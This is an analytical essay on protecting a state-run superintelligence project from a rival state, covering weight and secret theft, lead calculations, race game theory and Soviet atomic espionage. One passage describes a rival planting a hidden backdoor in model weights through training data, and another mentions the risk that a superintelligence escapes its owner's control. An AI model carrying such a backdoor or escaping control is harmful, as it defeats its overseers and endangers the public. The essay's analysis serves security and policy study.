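# Securing a National Superintelligence Project Against Capture by a Rival State

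## What a national superintelligence project is and how a rival could gain control of it

Artificial superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but some analysts and government advisers expect it to decide the balance of power between states, and want their own state to build it first. A national superintelligence project is an effort to build it that a state runs, funds or directs, in its own laboratories or through private companies. The best-known proposals are American, and they name China as the rival.

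A national superintelligence project can fail by producing nothing. It can also build the system but leave a rival state able to run it, steer it or give it orders, or the rival can steal the project's work and use it to finish first. The last two outcomes are called adversary control, and the risk of them affects nearly every design choice, from where the buildings are located to who may instruct the system.

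### How developers build, run and lose a model

Developers train a modern AI model by starting with a program that holds a very large set of adjustable numbers and feeding it text and other data. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the output misses its target. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. The resulting numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file. Running the model, called inference, means loading that file onto chips and computing a response to the user's request.

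Training and running AI models both require specialised processors called GPUs, and a data centre to house, power and cool them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, estimates that a site drawing three to five gigawatts, enough for two to three million American homes, could power about two million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The manufacturer TSMC makes most AI GPUs, largely in Taiwan, which China claims as its own.

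Chips and data are of limited use without algorithmic secrets, the training methods and design insights that let a developer build a model. A person can carry these secrets in their head. Researchers at leading laboratories told Harris and Harris that a single insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. In the brothers' hypothetical example, a thief with such an insight could spend $1 billion to train a model that would cost $10 billion with published methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar estimate in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that stolen secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He concluded that the secrets needed strong protection years before the weights did, because laboratories were already developing the methods on which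 later systems would depend.

Whoever steals a model's weights gets a finished model immediately, without paying to train it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than training would require. Harris and Harris judge that Russia lacks the hardware and talent to train a leading model but may well have enough hardware to run a stolen one.

Unlike stealing a bomb, copying a file leaves the original in place and working, so the owner may never learn that a second copy exists. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory. If anything, the comparison is too mild, since each duplicate bomb would have needed its own uranium or plutonium. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that two flaws in the company's defences went unrepaired for months. The researcher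 said that one opened access to the weights of its most valuable model, and that the other would have let any employee take weights off the servers undetected. A company spokesperson responded that the claims appeared outdated, as Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025).

After such a theft, the owner still has the system but loses its lead, the time it would take its nearest rival to get an equivalent. Harris and Harris point out that the owner can even fall behind, because the thief has the owner's discoveries as well as its own and has saved its budget for improving them. An owner with many more chips might still get better results from the same weights.

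### Whether it would be a weapon

"Dual-use" is the usual term for technology with both civil and military applications. A former cyber intelligence operator told Harris and Harris that this was a nice way to describe superintelligence, but "it'll be a weapon for all intents and purposes." Hacking is the plainest example. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage before superintelligence, at which AI roughly matches capable people across most mental work. He raised the prospect of a million programmers, each as good as the top one per cent of human programmers, available on demand. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his warning that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon."

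Bolder versions include overcoming nuclear deterrence, which works because neither side can be sure that a first strike would destroy all of the other's missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect the scenarios that worry other analysts: an AI that locates every submarine and mobile launcher, or one that designs a missile defence with no leaks. A state with either would hold a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or deter it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds to this definition that the leader could then consolidate its position indefinitely.

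For that to happen, several things have to go right in a row. The system must work and its owner must be able to steer it. The owner must turn its ideas into weapons or attacks before anyone catches up, and rivals must find no answer. Critics have gone after each of these steps. James Fearon, a political scientist and a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues, in the summary that Rendall and colleagues give, that countermeasures could thwart an attack on nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He also stresses that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), cite a view drawn from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, on which military strength depends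 mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones. They add that no laboratory can currently stop a state from stealing its model, and that sabotage or a missile strike could halt a leader's work almost at once. (They are also two of the three authors of the *Triple Risk* paper, so the pair of papers should not count as independent voices.)

A country that owns a superintelligence may not be able to steer it. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Edouard Harris doubted that a superintelligence would give a country much advantage under present methods of control, "because it's gonna do its own thing". His brother Jeremie called it the decisive source of strategic advantage, but he was describing its raw capability and agreed that control was an open question.

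Nobody can test any of this in advance. The doubts about production and countermeasures look strong for the first months after a breakthrough and weaker the longer a lead lasts. But a designer does not have to settle whether a decisive advantage is possible, because the fear of one itself affects how states behave. Rendall and colleagues observe that worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the worries were unjustified. Similarly, a rival that believes the weapon is possible will spy on the project even if that belief is wrong.

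That is a reason not to start a project as well as a reason to guard one. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race risks defeat by a rival, war, and loss of human control over the AI, and they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Harris and Harris argue that the race has already begun. If Rendall and colleagues are right, an openly declared American project could prompt China to start racing.

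### Four routes to adversary control

The simplest route is for the rival to steal a copy of the system's weights and run it on its own chips. Aschenbrenner worried most about a theft just before an "intelligence explosion", an accelerating loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. A rival that had been far behind could use the stolen model as an automated researcher and build its own superintelligence in parallel. The owner would then lose its lead and the time that lead gave it to make the system safe.

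Subversion means secretly altering the system to serve the rival while its owner still holds it. A former operative of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, gave Harris and Harris the example of the United States developing an AI "superweapon" while China or Russia has a backdoor in its weights, having gained the ability to read and write the training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. Until those conditions arise, the project looks like a success to everyone working on it. Subversion is closely related to theft, since an intruder who can read the training data may need only slightly more access to change it.

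A rival could gain control of the system without stealing files or tampering with it, by blackmailing or deceiving someone in its chain of command. That chain consists of the people and procedures that make an instruction valid, and secrecy tends to keep the number of people small. Harris and Harris warn that one person at a console might be able to launch a nation-crippling cyberattack without anyone else approving it or even knowing. They write mostly about domestic misuse, by an official or executive who uses the system for private ends, but a foreign rival could exploit the same weakness. They want the project to test its chain of command for signs of duress or foreign influence.

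The remaining route combines theft with sabotage. National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a sequence in which China notices that an American laboratory is close to superintelligence and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. China then sabotages the laboratory's further efforts in some deniable way and passes the stolen material to its own leading companies to finish. Some of the security specialists the brothers interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, thought this the most likely outcome of the present course. A former special forces operator estimated that one strike on a data centre that had cost about $2 billion would cost under $20,000, and the site's own head of security guessed that repairs would take at least six months.

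### Where the proposal came from

The idea that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Rendall and colleagues cite the book for that claim and for the observation that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead.

Aschenbrenner set out a plan for such a project in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him, allegedly for leaking. He had earlier written an internal memo criticising the company's security. He argued that superintelligence might arrive by the end of the decade and that private companies could not protect it from Chinese intelligence on their own. A security expert had told him that even after a private crash effort to improve security, China could probably steal the model weights if it made the theft its top priority. Reducing the chance of theft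 below 10%, the expert said, would require more or less a government project.

Official backing followed in November. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members of that advisory body approved, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI both as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most writers would call the second superintelligence. The commission asked Congress for multiyear authority to contract with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, the Defense Department's highest priority for industrial supplies. Neither measure would protect the resulting AI from theft. One commissioner told Axios (2025) that the project would run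 through contracts with AI companies, and left the details to the executive branch. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from a Washington policy group, likewise called for "moonshot" programmes on the Manhattan model.

In April 2025, Harris and Harris addressed how to secure such a project, a question the commission had left out. Perrigo notes that, despite their hawkish tone, they argue neither for nor against having one. They do insist that the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories.

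### How far to trust the Gladstone report

Much of the public discussion of these attacks relies on *America's Superintelligence Project*, so its evidence needs some care. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone AI as a company of four people that the US State Department hired in 2022 to study the risks of AI, and that interviewed more than 200 people for that work. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, the brothers spent twelve months interviewing over 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and executives, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a working AI data centre with former special forces and intelligence personnel. They also watched a live demonstration in which hackers reconstructed the design of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware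 running it.

The brothers name almost none of their sources and do not explain how they chose them. The public version blacks out many passages and randomises the length of the gaps. The brothers told Perrigo that an unredacted version circulated in the White House. Withholding names and details makes sense when the subject is how to wreck a data centre, but it stops readers from telling whether five people made a claim independently or one person made it and four repeated it. The firm also makes its money by advising government on these dangers.

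The material on physical weaknesses deserves the most confidence because it comes from people who have carried out such operations. They were looking at a particular building, and the man responsible for its security was there to answer them. The claims about theft have some outside support. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's services are far more capable.

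The claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory has weaker support. It rests largely on the opinions of former officials and on inference. Harris and Harris reason that if word of a flaw reached two consultants, Chinese intelligence probably had it too. They therefore recommend assuming that China knows every algorithmic secret the laboratories hold. That is a prudent planning assumption, but it is unproven, and they concede that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. Some of their sources also admit uncertainty. The former OpenAI researcher who accused the company's leaders of not caring about security added that this was "just my guess".

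## Estimating the lead, and what racing does to security

Security measures take time to build and slow down the people who work behind them. A project with a two-year lead can absorb a lot of this delay, but a two-month lead leaves room for almost none. The project's designer therefore has to find out whether a rival is trying to build superintelligence and, if so, how many months later the rival would finish.

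### Whether there is a race

During the Second World War the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany was doing the same. Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). His armaments chief and the physicists on the German project expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. The Americans kept racing Germany for almost three years after Hitler's decision.

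There should therefore be signs that a rival has decided to build something, as well as evidence that it could. China wants to lead in AI. *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (Remler, 2026), points out that China's latest Five-Year Plan puts AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. A related policy, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through the government and the economy. But these are plans for AI in general. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), cites evidence that China may care more about putting AI to wide use, while the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models.

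The American government was not clearly racing to superintelligence in 2024 either. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), most politicians in Washington wanted to keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require racing to superintelligence. Official language has since become more heated. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

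It is reasonable to say that there is an AI race but not yet a race to superintelligence. However, both would use the same laboratories, chips and researchers, so a government could turn the first into the second without building anything that a foreign observer would immediately notice.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes Wright's remark as an example of a nuclear analogy that is leading policy astray. The head of an AI company can make a fateful decision alone, as an American president can when ordering a nuclear launch. But the company head releases a product, which has no nuclear equivalent, and the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons finds the comparison useful mainly as a warning about giving one person so much power. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), the historian Adam Tooze objects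 that talk of Los Alamos sanitizes AI's origins in private business, where it grew out of the technology behind search engines and advertising.

Today's lead in AI is easier to measure than the lead in the race for the atomic bomb was in 1942, and harder to keep. Chinese and American developers can buy each other's AI models, test them and learn from them, whereas Germany could not buy an early version of the American bomb.

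### How far behind China is

Published estimates of the gap seem to contradict each other. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 10 to 15% over the year before last summer, by 9% in May 2026 and by 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% by October, but it may not use the same measure. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. He blamed American limits on chip exports, China's still-maturing chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

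Both kinds of figure can be right. A percentage compares test scores, which bunch together as models approach full marks. A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability when the whole field is moving very quickly, as it is now. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. On METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that rapid improvement has continued. At a doubling every four months, a nine-month lag is two and a quarter doublings, so the leader's models would manage tasks nearly five times as long.

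The number of Chinese competitors also makes the American lead harder to estimate, because the lead has to be measured against the fastest of them and it is hard to know which one to watch. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Remler counts seven whose systems already pose serious security problems. One of them, Zhipu, released a model in February 2026 that can run on Chinese-made Huawei chips and scored just behind the best American models of the previous months on popular coding tests.

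Remler would rather not base policy on the gap at all. He argues that doing so makes people complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and that a Chinese system that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. He is right about the threat to a project's computers, since an intruder's AI only has to be good enough to get in. But the gap still determines how much delay the project can accept.

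The published gap probably understates the lead a secret national project would have. It compares publicly released models, and part of China's progress comes from studying American products, including by distillation. A national project that released nothing would deny its rivals that help, so their lag could be longer than the published gap. How much longer is guesswork, but anything from three months to a year seems defensible on the late-2026 evidence.

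The lag may also change while the project is under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, a leading American developer, is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

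*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes how a small lead could widen rapidly once one side automates its AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that this may be less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks the findings strongly suggest that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderately strengthen the case that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

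The models also do some things badly. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Choosing what to research next calls for similar judgement. The project's designers should plan for the possibility that the lead could grow during the project, but should not count on that growth.

### What theft does to the lead

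A calculation shows why the length of the lead matters so much to security. Let L be the rival's lag in months if it steals nothing, and t its lag in months after a successful theft. Let p be the chance of a theft, and d the delay that security adds to the project.

If nobody steals the system, the owner's lead is L − d. If somebody does, the lead is either t or L − d, whichever is shorter, because stealing cannot make the rival slower than it would have been alone. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives:

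Expected lead = (1 − p)(L − d) + p · min(t, L − d)

The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, a thief ends up one month behind (t = 1), an unprotected project has an 80% chance of having its system stolen, and strong security lowers that chance to 30% but delays the project by three months.

| Rival's independent lag | Expected lead, no security | Expected lead, strong security | Delay at which security stops paying |
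|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.2 months | 6.6 months | 7.9 months |
| 9 months | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 months | 2.0 months | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 3 months | 1.4 months | 0 | 1.4 months |

If the project has a one-year lead, security doubles the expected lead and would be worth installing even if that took more than twice as long. Installing the same security would use up all of a three-month lead.

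The last column gives the delay at which the protected and unprotected leads are equal. This delay is (L − t) multiplied by a fraction that depends only on the chances of theft, here 0.5/0.7. L − t is the part of the lead that a thief could take away. It shrinks as the rival draws closer, but the security takes just as long to install. With these numbers, a three-month delay is no longer worthwhile once the rival is within about five months.

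A manager who drops security in a close race may therefore be reasoning correctly about the lead. The same is true of a manager who only believes the race is close, so a mistaken rumour about a rival could do real damage. A private company is under more pressure to drop security than a country is. Each leading American developer has other American developers close behind it, so its own L is shorter than the nation's, and it has less reason to accept a delay that would protect the national lead. The best remedy is to start early, because work on locks, buildings and vetting takes up little of the lead if it is done while the research still has years to run.

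The formula leaves out a lot. The value of t could be many months for a thief that is short of chips, or negative for one that pulls ahead of the owner. Nobody knows the value of p, and L can change if a rival learns of a national project and works harder.

The formula also measures only the lead, when the project is meant to avoid adversary control. In the bottom row of the table, the unprotected project has a lead of 1.4 months and the protected one has none, but in four cases out of five the unprotected project's rival is running a copy of its system a month later. Many governments would prefer a tie with a rival that had to build its own system. The formula also omits secret alteration of the system, even though a twelve-month lead with a subverted system is worth less than no lead.

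### Why more information can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard mathematical treatment of the pressure to cut corners when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. It covers precautions against accidents, but precautions against spies slow a team down in the same way.

Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by skipping precautions when μ is small.

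The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely if the team wins. The gain and the added risk balance when safety equals μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

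Now suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team's payoff is at most s − Δ if it wins and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It will let the leader win only if the second payoff is at least as large as the first, which requires s to be at most Δ/e. A leader with a narrow lead must therefore set its safety close to the minimum to deter the second team from overtaking.

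In between, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then take more care and weak teams take less.

With two teams, complete enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows everyone's. Ignorance helps because a team that might be far ahead has no particular rival to beat, but once it sees one close behind, it has a reason to drop its precautions. Halving the enmity lowers the 42% risk to 23%. When enmity is low and recklessness strongly affects who wins, however, full information can be safer than private information.

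In one version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. "Racing to the Precipice" called this fairly realistic in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. It is much less realistic now that anyone can look up how competitors' products rank. Espionage also reduces teams' ignorance, and it does extra harm because stealing a rival's methods narrows the gap as well as revealing it.

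The model has a major gap because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, it does not explain why the teams invest in the race. It assumes that every team is already racing and cannot choose to stay out.

### Whether a state can choose not to race

Abraham and colleagues model roughly that choice for two countries, each of which can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to succeed receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the greater risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, less than one half, of succeeding first.

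A country that accelerates alone expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a shared cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is larger, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.25 for x, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 produces a race and a shared cost of 3 makes restraint possible.

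Theft also weakens the incentive to race, though Abraham and colleagues mention it only indirectly, as a possible advantage of coming second. If the loser can copy the winner's system, B rises towards A, so a country that cannot keep a superintelligence secret has less to gain from building one first.

Another, more pessimistic RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but in a single round each does better by choosing sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and spread to other states.

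The two analyses disagree about the effect of repetition. In Abraham and colleagues' analysis, repeated rounds can support restraint because a country that cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and normal development brings large benefits in the meantime. If METR is right about the pace of progress, few rounds may be left. In both analyses, though, states hold back only once they think the shared danger is large enough, and neither analysis can establish how large it is.

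### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman ask what follows from the racers' own premises, without trying to settle how large the lead is. Those premises are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could keep up by spying on the project, but if it could not spy, it would have a reason to attack before the project finished. They argue that the United States could escape this dilemma in only three ways, none of which would help much. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its data centres and electricity use would reveal it. Or China might hold off attacking because it thinks it can win, but that requires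 a race so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

They add that a state that wins the race would still face two dangers. A decisive advantage would require a very sudden jump in the system's ability, which is when humans would find it hardest to control. And whoever commanded a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to overthrow the government at home.

The dilemma between spying and attack oversimplifies the real choice. Security reduces the chance of theft by degrees, so a rival may steal some things and miss others. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, also argues that preventive sabotage is not a credible threat, because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Still, a rival that can read the project's files has less reason to attack it, so a project that keeps spies out should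 expect more interest in sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to race only if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the last two payoffs in an unusual order, but only this reading fits the text.) A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This lets them argue that even imperfect inspections would be enough to justify holding back.

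That result depends heavily on the payoffs assumed. Suppose a state gets 9 if it races alone and 5 if both race. The game is still a trust dilemma, but a state should now hold back only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will too. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be controllable and hugely valuable will choose numbers like these, and will want inspections that hardly ever fail.

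### The racers' reply

Advocates of a national project can use one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will then build one. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show why trust matters, but it also shows that a state without that trust can have good reason to race.

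Some go further and expect racing to help. In a collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Others see a long lead as the best source of safety, since the leader can pause to check its work without being overtaken. If automated research lets a small lead grow into a large one, the months just before that point would matter a great deal.

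This is the best argument for racing, and it depends on security. In the invented example, an unprotected project with a year's lead keeps little more than three months of it, and the rival also gets the automated researcher. A state that races first and plans to secure its laboratories later takes most of the risks Katzke and Futerman describe but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against hostile AI. They would have it do this whichever country reaches AGI first, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This strategy would suit any government at present, because none can tell how long its lead is.

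### How much to let the rival see

A state that wants to avoid a race has to convince its rival that it is not racing. To explain why this is difficult, Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who studied why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is keeping its promise, but if they see too much, they learn things that make the state easier to defeat.

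Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a promising case because it would need the largest data centres and because no economy yet depends on it. The first reason has weakened since they wrote, because the most advanced models are now also commercial products, and a foreign observer cannot easily tell a data centre that serves customers from one that trains a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient training would make the problem harder.

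In *Racing to the Precipice*, information makes matters worse because the race has already begun, and learning that a rival is close behind tempts the leader to drop its precautions. The other paper is about the period before a race, when learning that the rival has not started gives a state a reason to wait. A national project should therefore be most willing to show the limits it has accepted, such as those on the size of its training runs, and least willing to show its methods or how close it is to finishing.

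That line is hard to maintain in practice. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the speed of the company's research, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The methods stayed secret, but every competitor still learned that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace.

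## Learning from earlier weapons that were stolen or turned on their makers

Nobody can measure how likely a rival is to steal a superintelligence, or how much the rival would gain from it. But states have lost control of other secret weapons and spying systems, and four cases are well documented. Soviet spies copied the design of the atomic bomb. Unknown people published hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Someone took over a suspected American backdoor by changing a constant in it. Chinese hackers entered American telephone networks and copied information related to police wiretaps.

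All four losses were discovered. Any theft that went undetected would be missing from this list, so these cases are better evidence of how states lose secrets than of how often they lose them.

### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, tried to hide its existence. It kept the secret from Germany and Japan, whose spies never got inside, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, but not from the Soviet Union, then an American ally.

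Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, lay behind a floodlit fence more than nine feet high. Censors read the mail and security officers monitored some long-distance calls, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that these measures caught no spies there. Across the whole Manhattan Project, however, security officers handled more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

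The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain. He offered to spy for the Soviets in late 1941 and later came to America with the British team. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, the method of enriching uranium that the United States later relied on almost exclusively, and from August 1944 he worked on the bomb itself. He gave the Soviets detailed written data about both. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, volunteered separately in November 1944. His material was less detailed, but it confirmed what Fuchs had reported about implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates.

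Confirmation was valuable because Soviet leaders distrusted their own spies. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recounts that a British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

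Fuchs went on spying until 1949. After the war MI5, Britain's security service, reviewed his record, including old allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. A secret American codebreaking project called Venona eventually exposed him. Soviet clerks had made a procedural error in encrypting their wartime cables, which let Venona's codebreakers read some of them years later. The cables exposed Hall too, but prosecutors could not use them in court without revealing Venona, as the Department of Energy's *The Venona Intercepts* explains. The public learned about Hall only in 1995, according to Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. They named a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019.

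Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union vary:

| Who made the estimate | Whose spying it covers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1950 | Fuchs | 1 to 2 years |
| Congressional staff, 1951 | Fuchs and three others, but not Hall | At least 18 months |
| William Laurence, *New York Times* science writer | Fuchs | 3 to 10 years |
| Department of Energy historians | All the spies | At least 12 to 18 months |

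The first figure comes from a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, and the next two from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). None of the three estimators could see Soviet records. Holloway, who later saw some of them, said only that the secrets saved "months or even years", as the Carnegie Corporation (1995) put it. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can quantify the time saved, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves. Twelve to eighteen months is a reasonable working figure, but it rests on informed judgement rather than measurement.

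Spying saved the Soviet Union only a limited amount of time because a design is a small part of what it takes to build a bomb. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that by 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and the programme's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, reckoned that it brought forward their first experimental reactor by a year. If he was right, that one lucky find saved almost as much time on the reactor as all the spying saved on the bomb, by the lower estimates.

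Stolen work can also be a dead end. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Beria's officials shared them with one team of physicists and withheld them from another. The second team, which included Andrei Sakharov, produced the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in 1953. By then the Americans had abandoned the version that Fuchs passed on.

### Why compartments and vetting failed

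Los Alamos compartmentalized its work so that people learned only what their jobs required. This worked quite well against spies among the junior staff. Carr (2020), a Los Alamos historian, judges in *Oscar Seborer* that Seborer, an army technician, could have understood only a few of the bomb's electronic components. Another spy, the machinist David Greenglass, sketched the bomb but could not supply a formula describing its explosive lenses when a Soviet official asked for one. His handlers later decided he was not worth a second visit.

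The rules were much looser for scientists. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, complained that it revealed too much, and they compromised by excluding technicians. Fuchs could therefore attend meetings that cut across the laboratory's divisions. The rules kept secrets from people who would have struggled to use them, but Fuchs, the spy best qualified to understand those secrets, could still collect them. Groves probably couldn't have avoided this altogether, because somebody had to understand most of the bomb to solve its problems.

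Vetting failed for more ordinary reasons. Britain gave a written assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy, and American officials made no enquiries of their own because Britain was a sovereign ally. The British had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named him as a communist, but had no way to check them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also blamed the effort to keep some 200,000 workers quiet, which drew attention away from the few hundred who knew enough to do serious harm. It thought the greatest single cause was probably the urgency of the war, so hurrying to beat Germany probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to spy on the project.

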